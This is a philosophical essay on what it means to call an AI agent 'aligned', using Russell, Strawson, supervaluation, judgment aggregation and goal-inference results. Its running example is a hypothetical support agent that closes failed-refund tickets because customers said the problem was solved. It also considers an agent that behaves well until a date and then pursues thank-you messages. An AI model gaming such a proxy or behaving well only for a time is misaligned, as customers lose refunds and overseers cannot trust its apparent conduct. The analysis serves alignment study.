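"The agent's goal" is a definite description, a phrase that is supposed to pick out one thing by a condition that only that thing meets. The standard example is "the present King of France", which picks out nobody. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, argued that such phrases mean nothing by themselves and that we should analyse the whole sentence. "The father of Charles II was executed" means that one and only one person fathered Charles II, and that this person was executed. Treated the same way, "the agent's goal is the intended goal" means:

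> One and only one goal is the agent's, and that goal is the intended one.

This is false if the agent has no goal and, according to Russell, also false if it has several. In version two, philosophers who agree that A1 and A2 are tied may still disagree about whether the agent has both goals or neither, but the developer's claim is false either way. The developer wrongly assumed that the agent had exactly one goal to compare with the intended one.

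"The agent is not aligned" is then ambiguous. Russell noticed that the King of France appears neither on a list of bald things nor on a list of things that are not bald, although logic seems to require that he be one or the other. (Russell joked that Hegelians, with their love of synthesis, would conclude that he wears a wig.) The solution is that "the King of France is not bald" can mean two things. It may say that there is such a king and he has hair, which is false, or it may deny that there is a bald King of France, which is true. The same two readings are available for the agent:

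| "The agent is not aligned" | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| It has exactly one goal, and that goal is not the intended one. | True | False |
| It is not the case that it has exactly one goal and that this goal is the intended one. | True | True |

An auditor who reports that version two "is not aligned" could therefore be right and still mislead the company. Most readers would assume that the agent has some other goal, and engineers might spend weeks looking for the goal behind the 48 closures when there isn't one. On the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano called a system misaligned "if it's not trying to do what we want it to do". Read literally, this covers version two, but his example is a system that wants a lot of paperclips, which is a definite rival goal.

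Russell's analysis has an awkward result on the acceptable-goal reading. If nothing settles whether an agent wants problems solved or wants them solved politely, "its goal is acceptable" is false, because the agent has no single goal. It would be better to say that every goal we could correctly attribute to the agent is acceptable, which avoids the definite description "its goal".

A deeper problem is that it may be unsettled whether the agent has exactly one goal. Ordinary usage allows both the more-than-half rule, which gives version two exactly one goal, and the 90% rule, which gives it neither A1 nor A2. Russell's "one and only one" is therefore as unsettled as the original question, and his verdict of "false" holds only if we have already decided that a tie means there is no single goal.

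### Strawson's alternative

Strawson (1950), in *On Referring*, thought that a person who calls the King of France bald takes for granted that France has a king, rather than asserting it. If there is no king, the question of whether the statement is true doesn't arise. On this view, "version two is aligned" and "version two is not aligned" both presuppose that version two has exactly one goal. It doesn't, so neither is true or false. The developer hasn't said anything false, so it would be wrong to reply "no, it isn't" and better to reply "it doesn't have a goal of the kind you're assuming". On both Strawson's view and Russell's, "version one is aligned" is false, because version one has one goal and it isn't the intended one.

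Strawson's view is more plausible for some sentences than others. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional Account of Descriptions* notes that it is much less plausible for "The King of France is sitting in that chair", presumably because we can look at the chair and see that he isn't in it. Similarly, "Its goal made it resend this refund" is false if the payment log shows that the agent never resent the refund, whether or not its goal is fixed.

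According to Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, Russell replied that whether to call such sentences false is "purely a verbal question". Tensmeyer thinks this may be true but doesn't help much, since Russell and Strawson surely disagree about something of substance. The choice matters little to the company as long as the developer makes only one claim, because that claim isn't true on either account.

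The difference between Russell's and Strawson's accounts matters more when a claim is part of a longer one. Suppose a certificate says that the agent is aligned *and* keeps customers' data private. On Russell's account, the certificate is false for version two even if it keeps the data private. Strawson's account needs a rule for combining a truth-value gap with an ordinary truth. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses one from the logician Stephen Kleene for AI models that check text against several rules. Text that violates one rule fails the whole set, but if there are no violations and the judge is unsure about one rule, it should be unsure about the set. This concerns the judge's uncertainty, but the same rule works for truth-value gaps. It makes the certificate false if version two leaks data, and otherwise neither true nor false.

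Kleene's rules also leave "version two is aligned or it is not aligned" without a truth value. Many people think a sentence of this form has to be true, and supervaluation counts it as true.

### Could it be partly true?

Some philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. If a man has a little hair, "he is bald" might be true to degree 0.6. On this view, "version two is aligned" could be partly true, and a developer who asserts it without qualification would overstate how true it is.

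This differs from the more common idea that *alignment* comes in degrees. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which discusses military AI, defines alignment as the degree to which a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs match what its commanders intend, and asks what counts as aligned enough. A statement about degree can still be simply true, as "she is 170 centimetres tall" can be. It is simply true, for example, that version two would do what the company wants on 52 of the 100 split tickets.

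That measurement is difficult to turn into a degree of truth. The obvious figure is 0.52, but it is unclear why only the split tickets should count. If we include the 10,000 ordinary ones, A1 fits version two on 10,052 of 10,100 tickets, or 99.5%. A1 likewise fits version one on 99% of tickets, even though version one would close every failed refund that the customer had called solved. Reporting version one as "99% aligned" would hide the only tickets that reveal its goal.

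Combining degrees also causes a problem. On the usual rules, the degree of a sentence's negation is 1 minus the degree of the sentence, and "P and Q" is as true as the less true of the two. If "version two is aligned" is true to degree 0.52, then "version two is aligned and is not aligned" is true to degree 0.48. It is strange for a contradiction to be nearly half true, though some degree theorists accept this. A figure like 0.52 is also easy to mistake for a probability. A 52% chance that the agent's goal is A1 would be a reason to test the agent further, but further tests would not settle a claim that is only partly true.

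### True for one interpreter and false for another

Relativists would say that "this model is aligned" is incomplete until we add who is interpreting the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a "reference frame". A frame specifies where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables we use to trace the causes of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. We need a further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

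In *Real Patterns*, Dennett reaches a similar conclusion about ties like the one in version two. Brown and Jones interpret the same woman, Ella, and sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Each attributes their own failed predictions to noise. Dennett thinks the choice between their interpretations could be up to the observer, who would make it on practical grounds.

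On this view, a developer who treats the 48 closures as noise can truly say that version two is aligned, and a critic who treats the 52 continuations as noise can truly say that it isn't. The developer's only mistake is not saying how they interpret the record. That omission is serious if a customer is listening, because the customer will expect the agent to keep working on the next failed refund, and its record makes that only slightly more likely than not.

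A passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground. People accept this relativity because we can convert each description into the other and both give the same predictions. Brown's and Jones's interpretations give different predictions, so Dennett rejects Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Under relativism, some interpretations can still be better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but suggest that predictive power might be one. By that principle, A2 is clearly the better interpretation of version one, so a developer can't make version one aligned by choosing a generous frame. For version two, the developer could report every interpretation that remains. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist who similarly wants to find all the ways a system can be consistently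 interpreted as pursuing a goal. Supervaluation starts from a list of such interpretations.

### What if the company hasn't decided what it wants?

So far only the agent's goal has been in doubt, but real developers' intentions are often unclear too. Christiano's essay says that "what H wants", where H is the person the system works for, is an even more problematic idea than "trying". Großmann points out that a person's "intention" could be their explicit instruction, their broader goal, the consequence they expected, or an outcome they would have endorsed. These can differ, and developers may never have thought about the cases where they do.

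Written rules can only partly settle whether a model is aligned. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues asked three AI models to judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement was 0.42 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the rules, which may or may not mean that some judges misread them. For *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers told AI judges to read the same rules broadly or narrowly, and in some scenarios the two instructions led to opposite verdicts.

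*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) mentions a distinction between one reader finding a rule unclear and several readers disagreeing about how it applies. Readers can each be confident and still disagree, so one department head's confidence about what a company intends doesn't show that the company's intention is settled.

Suppose the ticket company told its engineers only to make sure that "every issue is resolved". The head of support meant that the customer's problem should be solved. The head of sales meant that the customer should say it was solved, because customers who say so tend to renew their contracts. Nobody noticed the difference, and nothing in the company's records favours one over the other. There are now two candidate standards, and with three candidate goals they give six combinations:

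| Agent's goal | Standard: the problem is solved | Standard: the customer says it is solved |
|---|---|---|
| A1: the problem is solved | Aligned | Not aligned |
| A2: the customer says it is solved | Not aligned | Aligned |
| A3: the ticket stays closed for 30 days | Not aligned | Not aligned |

An agent that definitely has A3 is misaligned whichever standard the company chooses. Version one definitely has A2, so whether it is aligned depends on the standard. A developer who calls it aligned may understand the agent perfectly and still wrongly imply that the company has chosen a standard. Version two, with A1 and A2 tied, leaves four combinations of goal and standard open, and it is aligned in two of them. That doesn't mean it has a 50% chance of being aligned, because nothing makes one combination the real one.

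"The intended goal" is also a definite description. So on Russell's view, if the company had no single goal in mind, no agent is aligned with the intended goal, not even one whose goal is definitely A1. On Strawson's view, the claim that an agent is aligned with the intended goal would be neither true nor false for any agent.

The table leaves out the kind of agent in Christiano's definition, which tries to do *what the person wants*, whatever that turns out to be. If the ticket agent had this goal, it would match the company's intention whichever standard was correct, because its aim would change with the standard. If a refund failed but the customer was satisfied, it might well ask the company what to do. So we can't always treat the agent's goal and the company's standard as independent and count up the combinations.

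The company can also settle on a standard. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did something similar for content moderation in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They replaced one-paragraph definitions of categories such as harassment with long documents that specified how to classify borderline cases, and used disagreements between AI models to find gaps. Pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations with the short definitions, while the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 with the long ones.

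A company that waits for the results can choose whichever standard its agent meets. Großmann worries about the opposite abuse, in which people call almost any harmful outcome "unintended" after the event. Fixing the standard in advance would prevent both, much as courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time of the action. If the company decides before testing that it wants problems solved, version one is definitely not aligned. Version two remains tied between A1 and A2, because the company's decision adds no facts about the agent.

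## How does supervaluation over goal attributions work?

Supervaluation counts a sentence as true if it is true on every goal attribution that the facts leave open, false if it is false on every one, and neither true nor false otherwise. It does this without breaking the tie between A1 and A2 in version two. Philosophers developed the method for empty names, scientific terms and vague words, and it applies to goals with few changes.

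### Pegasus, mass and a pink blob

Bas van Fraassen introduced supervaluations in 1966 to deal with names that refer to nothing. "Pegasus has wings" is arguably neither true nor false, since there is no Pegasus, yet "Pegasus has wings or Pegasus does not have wings" looks like a truth of logic. *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, Fodor and Lepore's 1996 critique of the method, describes van Fraassen's solution. We arbitrarily assign true or false to each simple sentence that lacks a truth value, leave the other simple sentences as they are, and work out longer sentences by ordinary logic. "Pegasus has wings" is true on some of these assignments and false on others, but the either-or sentence is true on all of them. The supervaluation counts a sentence as true if it is true on every assignment, counts it as false if it is false on every assignment, and otherwise gives it no truth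 value.

Hartry Field applied a similar idea to scientific terms in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton's followers had one word, "mass", where Einstein's theory has two quantities: relativistic mass, which increases with a body's speed, and rest mass, which doesn't. Field thought there was no fact about which one the Newtonians were referring to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their word as "partially referring" to both.

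Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass stays the same when it speeds up. The first belief is true only of relativistic mass, and the second only of rest mass. On Field's account, neither belief was simply true or false, but the two together were false because no single quantity fits both.

Field later gave an example of a perfect tie in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i, which are symmetrical in that swapping them throughout mathematics leaves every truth true. Suppose another community has its own symbol for one of them. Nothing about their mathematics could favour translating it as i rather than −i, and Field thinks it would be a mistake to suppose that one translation is still the correct one. A1 and A2 are not symmetrical like this, because different actions are best under each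 on the split tickets. They are tied for version two only because the agent's choices divide almost evenly between them.

Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, applied the method to vague words. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, but "the blob is pink and small" is unsettled. Each sentence joins two unsettled claims with "and", so rules that use only the status of the parts, such as Kleene's, wrongly give both sentences the same status. Fine instead considers every acceptable way of making the words precise. Some of these make the blob both pink and small, but none makes it both pink and red. Fine calls logical ties between unsettled sentences, like the one between "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red", "penumbral connections". He argues that a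 vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it completely precise.

### A table for the ticket agent

Suppose the full facts about a ticket agent leave the goal attributions A1, A2 and A3 equally good, so that these three are its admissible attributions. A sentence is **supertrue** if it is true on all of them and **superfalse** if it is false on all of them. We can use the operator "determinately" to express supertruth in the same language as the sentences themselves. "Determinately p" is true if p is supertrue, and false otherwise.

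| Sentence | A1: problem solved | A2: customer says so | A3: stays closed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is aligned. | True | False | False | Neither |
| It is not aligned. | False | True | True | Neither |
| It is aligned or it is not aligned. | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| If it aims at the customer's say-so, it is misaligned. | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| It aims to delete customer records. | False | False | False | Superfalse |
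| It is determinately aligned. | False | False | False | Superfalse |

We fill in each column by assuming that the attribution at the top is correct and applying ordinary logic. The conditional in the fourth row is true on A2 because the agent then lacks the intended goal. It is also true on A1 and A3, because its "if" part is false there and logicians count any conditional with a false "if" part as true. In version two, where only A1 and A2 are tied, crossing out the A3 column changes none of the overall results.

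So the company can say some things outright about an agent whose goal is unfixed, such as that it doesn't aim to delete records. It can't say that the agent is misaligned, because that is false on A1, even though it is true on A2 and A3. If the facts ruled out A1 but left A2 and A3 tied, "it is not aligned" would become supertrue. The agent would then be definitely misaligned, even though there would be no fact about exactly what it wanted.

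If all the tied goals are acceptable, "its goal is acceptable" is supertrue, so supervaluation also avoids the awkward result that Russell's analysis had on the acceptable-goal reading.

A goal attribution usually includes beliefs, which have to change along with the goal. Suppose an agent closes a failed-refund ticket, and two explanations are tied. In one, it has A1 and thinks the refund went through. In the other, it has A2 and knows that the refund failed. "It wants the problem solved" and "it thinks the refund went through" are then both unsettled, but "if it wants the problem solved, it thinks the refund went through" is supertrue. An evaluator who took the goal from one explanation and the belief from the other could describe an agent that wants the problem solved, knows that it isn't, and closes the ticket anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar warning about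 words. "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank" can use "bank" in two senses, but supervaluation agrees with ordinary logic only if each word keeps one sense throughout a sentence.

The table assumes that the facts have already ruled out every goal attribution they can. If the company made a table for version one using only the 10,000 ordinary tickets, "it is aligned" would come out as neither true nor false only because the company hadn't yet found out that the claim is false.

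### Some goal, but no particular goal

The agent has a goal in every column of the table, so "some goal is its goal" is supertrue. But "its goal is A1" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for A2 and A3. This is odd, because someone who hears that the agent has some goal will expect it to have a particular one.

Fine's theory has the same consequence for baldness. Every precise definition of "bald" draws a line at some number of hairs, so it is supertrue that a single hair separates the bald from the not bald, but it is not supertrue of any particular number that the line falls there. The encyclopedia describes a worry about the "ontological honesty" of asserting that there is a cut-off and then saying, when pressed, that one doesn't mean there is really a sharp one.

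Rosanna Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) was the first book-length defence of supervaluationism. According to Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003), Keefe answers that a "some" sentence can be true without any of its instances being true, and that theories of conversation might explain why we still hesitate to assert such a sentence. The company can also avoid misleading people by being careful about where it puts "determinately". For the agent in the table, "determinately, some goal is its goal" is true, while "some goal is determinately its goal" is false.

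Supervaluation also can't provide evidence that an AI system has a goal in the first place. "Some goal is its goal" is supertrue only because whoever drew up the table gave the agent a goal in every column. If the 90% rule is an acceptable way to use the word "goal", version two's table needs another column, in which the system has neither A1 nor A2 as its goal, and "some goal is its goal" may not be true there.

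### Excluded middle without bivalence

Supervaluation keeps the law of excluded middle, which says that every sentence of the form "p or not p" is true, but gives up bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. "It is aligned or it is not aligned" is supertrue even when neither half is true or false.

Fine defends this by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish. "John went to the bank" is true in one sense of "bank" and false in the other, so it isn't true without qualification, and neither is its denial. But we can agree that John either went to the bank or didn't without asking which kind of bank the speaker means. Michael Tye objected that logic applies to sentences only after we have disambiguated them. On this view, the either-or sentence would be true whichever meaning we chose, but that doesn't make it true before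 we choose one.

Tye may be right about the word "true", but the alternatives also have drawbacks. Under Kleene's rules, even "if it aims at the customer's say-so, it is misaligned" has no truth value for this agent, because both parts are unsettled. Yet the sentence follows from what the company means by "aligned", and engineers need to rely on it whether or not the agent's goal is fixed.

### Why some proofs stop working

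To prove "if p, then q", people usually assume p and derive q from it. This method, called conditional proof, can fail once the language contains "determinately".

Most supervaluationists call an argument valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever its premises are. By this standard, "the agent is determinately aligned" follows from "the agent is aligned", because the first is supertrue whenever the second is. Conditional proof would then give us "if the agent is aligned, it is determinately aligned". But that conditional is false on A1, where the agent is aligned but not determinately aligned. Fine noticed in 1975 that conditional proof fails in this way.

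Proof by contradiction fails in the same way, and an auditor could easily make the mistake. The auditor might assume that the agent is aligned and infer that it is determinately aligned. The table shows that it isn't, so the auditor would conclude that the agent is not aligned. But the same steps, starting from the assumption that the agent is *not* aligned, would prove that it is.

Keefe accepts that the old rules fail and offers weaker ones. If q follows from p, we may conclude only "if *determinately* p, then q". Keefe suggests that we confused the old rule with this one. Weatherson replies that the new rules are too weak to be very useful, since we can't even prove "if p, then p" with them.

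Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, prefers "local" validity, on which an argument is valid if its conclusion is true on every attribution that makes its premises true. "The agent is aligned" then no longer implies "the agent is determinately aligned", because A1 is a counterexample, and conditional proof works again. This seems the better choice for evaluators, who often reason from suppositions, such as "suppose it wants the ticket to stay closed; what would it do here?" They would have to remember that supposing the agent has a goal is not the same as supposing that it determinately has it.

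### Is supertruth the same as truth?

We normally take for granted that "the agent is aligned" is true if and only if the agent is aligned. Williamson argued that supervaluationists can't accept this if they also believe in truth-value gaps. For the ticket agent, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent is aligned or it is not aligned.
2. If it is aligned, then "it is aligned" is true.
3. If it is not aligned, then "it is not aligned" is true.
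4. So one of the two sentences is true.

In the table, neither sentence is supertrue. Supervaluationists must therefore reject steps 2 and 3 or stop equating truth with supertruth.

Keefe rejects the steps, at least as principles without exceptions. According to Weatherson, Keefe thinks the usual arguments for them are circular because they assume there are no truth-value gaps. Keefe accepts a similar claim, that "the agent is aligned" and "'the agent is aligned' is true" follow from each other, in the sense that if one is supertrue, so is the other.

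Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin choose the second option. In a passage quoted in *The T-schema and its semantic derivation*, they say that "true" is itself vague. If it is unsettled whether Harry is bald, it is also unsettled whether "Harry is bald" is true, so the two remain connected. Field proposes a similar variant in *LEM and determinate truth value*, a 1998 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. On this variant, if George is a borderline case, "George is bald" is either true or false, but not *determinately* either. Matti Eklund notes in *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy* that Quine also combined indeterminacy with bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. Quine accepted this principle even though he thought some sentences were true on one acceptable assignment of meanings and false on another.

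*Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) argues, against Williamson, that supervaluationists can give up truth-value gaps without becoming epistemicists. Both views would then say that "the agent is aligned" is true or false and that nobody can find out which. Epistemicists explain this by our ignorance of where the boundary lies, whereas supervaluationists explain it by the fact that nothing singles out one attribution.

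The choice between theories of truth may not matter much to the company. *Vague So Untrue* quotes David Lewis as writing that when language is not fully decisive, super-truth replaces truth "as the goal of a cooperative speaker attempting to impart information". If that is right, a developer who wants to inform customers should call the agent aligned only if it is determinately aligned, whichever theory is correct.

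### Does the method change the subject?

Fodor and Lepore's objection is more basic. Suppose Al has hair on one ninth of his head, and there is no fact about whether someone with that much hair is bald. They argue that the absence of such a fact is part of what "bald" means. If so, a precise definition on which Al is bald defines a different word that sounds the same, and we can't learn anything about English from what is true in that new language. Supervaluationists already require their precise definitions to preserve conceptual truths such as "nothing is both red and pink". Fodor and Lepore see no reason to make an exception for the truth that Al's case is unsettled.

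Fine suggested that making a word more precise preserves its identity as long as every clear case keeps its truth value. Fodor and Lepore reply with a calendar example. If a reform skipped a day, so that the third of next month fell on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, the word "Tuesday" would apply to different days but keep its meaning. But if a reform created a six-day week in which Wednesday followed Monday, its meaning would change. They conclude that a word's identity depends on keeping its conceptual truths, not its clear cases.

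Supervaluationists have a better reply, based on how Fine defines "determinately". Whether Al is determinately bald depends on all the acceptable definitions at once, so "it is not determinate whether Al is bald" remains true even on a definition that makes him bald. The conceptual truth therefore holds on every acceptable definition. Fodor and Lepore could still ask why truth on a definition counts as a kind of truth at all, if a sentence can be true on a definition while being necessarily unsettled. Fine would answer that if a sentence is true however we settle the meaning of its words, its truth doesn't depend on our settling that meaning.

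The objection has some force against version two if the tie comes from the word "goal". Engineers who choose between the more-than-half rule and the 90% rule are making that word more precise. Fodor and Lepore could say that, as people actually use the word, an agent with a 48–52 split has no settled goal. They would then deny that an agent with exactly these dispositions could have A1 as its goal, so the A1 column would describe some other agent.

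But goal attributions can also work like Field's two kinds of mass. Rest mass and relativistic mass are two quantities that each do part of what Newtonians expected of mass, not more precise meanings that someone invented for Newton's word. Similarly, A1 and A2 each explain part of what version two does. When we assume that A1 is correct, we keep all 48 closures and treat them as slips, rather than imagining an agent that behaves better.

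### The five conditions

Supervaluation isn't the only way to combine conflicting attributions. In their November 2026 paper, List and colleagues consider every possible rule for getting from what is true on several "perspectives" to what is true overall. They borrow their tools from judgment aggregation, the theory of how a court or committee can combine its members' opinions. If we treat each goal attribution as a perspective, their five conditions are:

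- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every combination of perspectives, provided that each one obeys ordinary logic.
- **Consequence-closed truth:** anything that follows from overall truths is itself true overall.
- **Global unanimity preservation:** if the perspectives agree about every sentence, the overall result is what they agree on.
- **Sentence-wise independence:** whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which perspectives make *that sentence* true.
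- **Sensitivity:** every perspective can make a difference to the result in at least some circumstances.

List and colleagues prove that supervaluation is the only rule that meets all five.

The proof relies mainly on decisive groups of perspectives, meaning groups whose agreement makes a sentence true overall even when every other perspective disagrees. Suppose A1 and A2 form a decisive group, and so do A2 and A3. Take one sentence that is true only on A1 and A2, and another that is true only on A2 and A3. Both are true overall, so their conjunction is too. But the conjunction is true only on A2, so A2 is decisive by itself. In general, the overlap between any two decisive groups is also decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group contained in all the others. Perspectives outside this group would never affect whether a sentence is true overall. Sensitivity rules that out, so the group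 includes every perspective, and a sentence is true overall only if all the perspectives agree.

### Majorities and quotas

A majority rule breaks the second condition. Suppose a refund has failed and the customer will notice the missing money next week. "The agent's goal favours resending the refund" is true on A1 and A3, and "The agent is misaligned" is true on A2 and A3, so the majority rule makes both sentences true. But it makes their conjunction false, because they are true together only on A3. The rule would also make it true that the agent's goal is A1, A2 or A3, while making each of the three separate claims, that it is A1, that it is A2 and that it is A3, false.

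A higher quota can prevent outright contradictions. List and colleagues show that the quota must exceed (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest set of sentences that can't all be true but would be consistent if we removed any one of them. The two claims about the refund agent and the denial of their conjunction form a set of three, so avoiding that contradiction requires a quota above two thirds. With three attributions, a sentence would then have to be true on all three to be accepted.

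Even if the quota is very high, two claims can each meet it while their conjunction, which follows from them, does not. With 100 admissible attributions and a quota of 95%, two reassuring claims about the agent might each be true on 95 attributions but both be true on only 90. The company could then truthfully make each claim on a separate certificate, but not both on the same one. Only a quota of 100%, which is what supervaluation requires, avoids this.

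Majority rule never produces a contradiction if we can arrange the perspectives in a line so that, for every sentence, those on which it is true are all to the left or all to the right of the rest. Different cut-offs for a single vague word such as "bald" might line up this way. The three goals don't, because whichever one we put in the middle, the sentence "this is the agent's goal" is true of it only on the middle perspective.

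Counting attributions is also somewhat arbitrary. We could split A2 into two attributions, one where the agent aims for customers to say by email that their problem is solved and one where it aims for them to say so by any means. That would add one to the count for "it is misaligned" without changing anything about the agent. It wouldn't affect whether "it is aligned" is supertrue, because a single attribution that makes the sentence false is enough to rule that out.

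### Subvaluation and the privileged attribution

Subvaluation counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one perspective, and false if it is false on at least one. If perspectives disagree about whether the agent is aligned, "the agent is aligned" is both true and false. This resembles Lewis's more daring way of describing Karl. Subvaluation violates the second condition, because "it is aligned" and "it is not aligned" can both be true while their conjunction is not. List and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that meets the other four conditions and a counterpart of the second, which concerns what follows from rejecting sentences rather than from accepting them.

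Under subvaluation, a developer could truthfully advertise the agent as aligned, so subvaluation is a bad rule for assurances, but it is more useful for warnings. "The agent is misaligned" is true under subvaluation exactly when "the agent is aligned" is not supertrue, so a company that required supertruth for assurances and accepted subvaluation for warnings would need to run only one test.

List and colleagues prove that no rule can meet all the other conditions if every sentence must be either true or false overall, and never both. If we give up sensitivity, the only rules left are "dictatorships", in which one perspective alone determines whether each sentence is true or false overall. They derive this from a theorem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

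Epistemicists accept dictatorship, since they think that only one way of drawing the boundary of "bald" is correct. Similarly, if a goal is unknown, one attribution is correct, but we can't use the theorem to work out which. So whether A1, A2 and A3 should all count depends on whether the goal is unknown or indeterminate, which we can't determine mathematically. The result about dictatorship also assumes a finite number of perspectives, whereas the theorem about supervaluation holds for infinitely many. This matters for goals because an agent might, for example, aim to solve problems only until some future date, and there is no limit to the dates we could choose.

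### Should every attribution have a veto?

The theorem supports supervaluation over goals only if its conditions make sense for goals. Unrestricted domain is the least natural condition. It allows any perspective to make any consistent set of sentences true, but "it aims at the customer's say-so" could never be true on A1. List and colleagues have a second theorem that avoids this problem by using a single, fixed set of perspectives. It requires the overall truths to be consistent and closed under consequence, and two sentences that are true on exactly the same perspectives to have the same overall status. Each perspective must also be able to make the difference between some pair of sentences. These conditions again lead to supervaluation, and they seem reasonable for goals, although List and colleagues don't defend them. Someone might want "it is aligned" to meet a higher standard than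 a less important sentence with the same pattern of support, but a claim's importance is a reason to be careful about acting on it, not to think it less true.

Consequence-closed truth is hard to give up, since engineers want to combine claims about an agent and draw conclusions from them. Unanimity is harmless in principle, but agreement among the attributions means little if the evaluators left out a serious one. Sentence-wise independence is more controversial, and Kleene's rules violate it because they determine the status of a compound sentence from the status of its parts. The conditional about the customer's say-so is a good reason to prefer supervaluation on this point.

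Goals differ most from borderline cases of baldness in their sensitivity. Under supervaluation, any one attribution can stop a sentence from being true, so all attributions have equal standing. That is fair if they are equally correct, as the definition of an unfixed goal requires, but much less so if one explains the agent's behaviour briefly and accurately while another is a contrived alternative that happens to fit. Even for version two, A1 has a slight advantage.

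No rule can give better attributions more weight while meeting the other four conditions. List and colleagues show that if we drop sensitivity alone, the remaining rules are all "oligarchies", in which only some attributions count and a sentence is true if and only if it is true on all of those. Any attribution that counts can therefore prevent a sentence from being true by itself. If the company admits the hypothesis that the agent will solve problems until the end of the year and then collect only thank-you messages, "it is aligned" cannot be supertrue, however well A1 explains everything the agent does before then.

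## Which goal attributions should count?

Under supervaluation, a single admissible attribution can stop a sentence from being true, so every result depends on which attributions are admissible. If the company's list for the ticket agent contains only A1 (the problem is solved), "it is aligned" is supertrue. If the list also contains A2 (the customer says it is solved), the sentence is neither true nor false. If the list contains only A2, the sentence is superfalse.

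The company therefore needs constraints that specify which facts about the agent rule out which goal attributions. Some constraints depend more on the interpreter than on the agent.

### What the agent would do

The least controversial constraint is that an attribution must fit both what the agent does and what it would do. This constraint can rule out the hypothesis that the agent will solve problems until the end of the year and then collect only thank-you messages. That hypothesis fits the agent's record so far, but if the agent would keep solving problems in January, the hypothesis is inadmissible and cannot prevent the agent from counting as aligned.

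The interpreter still has to decide which situations to count. Someone could send the agent a ticket of random characters, and it would respond in some way. Nothing about the network determines whether that response should count as much as its response to a ticket about a failed refund.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes a theorem about how much an agent's behaviour in changed circumstances can reveal. Researchers change one part of an environment at a time and tell the agent about each change. If the agent always does nearly as well as the best possible policy would, then in almost all cases that meet the theorem's conditions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that bears on its goal. But how well the agent does is measured by a utility function, so we have to choose a goal before we can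 use the theorem to infer what the agent has learned about the world.

### One behaviour, many goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who can already predict everything a person will do. The observer still has to work out what the person wants, and more observation can't help with that.

They split behaviour into a reward function R, which represents the person's goal, and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with that goal and that way of pursuing it would behave exactly as observed.

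For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner simply follows π.
- The reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
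- The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

Potential shaping also produced different rewards for the same behaviour. A competent agent would treat those rewards alike, but the goals here can be opposites.

If every compatible pair were admissible, the company would learn almost nothing from supervaluation about what its agent wants. The sentence "It aims to delete customer records" was superfalse when the only candidates were A1, A2 and A3 (the ticket stays closed for 30 days). That sentence would now have no truth value, because one compatible pair combines that aim with a planner that is hopeless at deleting records. The only sentences still supertrue would be truths of logic, consequences of definitions (such as "if it aims at the customer's say-so, it is misaligned") and plain descriptions of behaviour.

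### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring the simplest pair doesn't reliably rule out the three odd pairs, because they are among the simplest compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each odd pair takes little more than a program for π, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than π, because applying p to R produces π.

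Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each offer came from this bias and how much came from wanting the goods.

They offer this only as a conjecture, with fairly weak support. A reasonable pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to specify π. If people really do act by combining goals with flawed ways of pursuing them, the shortest program for π may contain both parts. The odd pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable pair, since they have to contain π.

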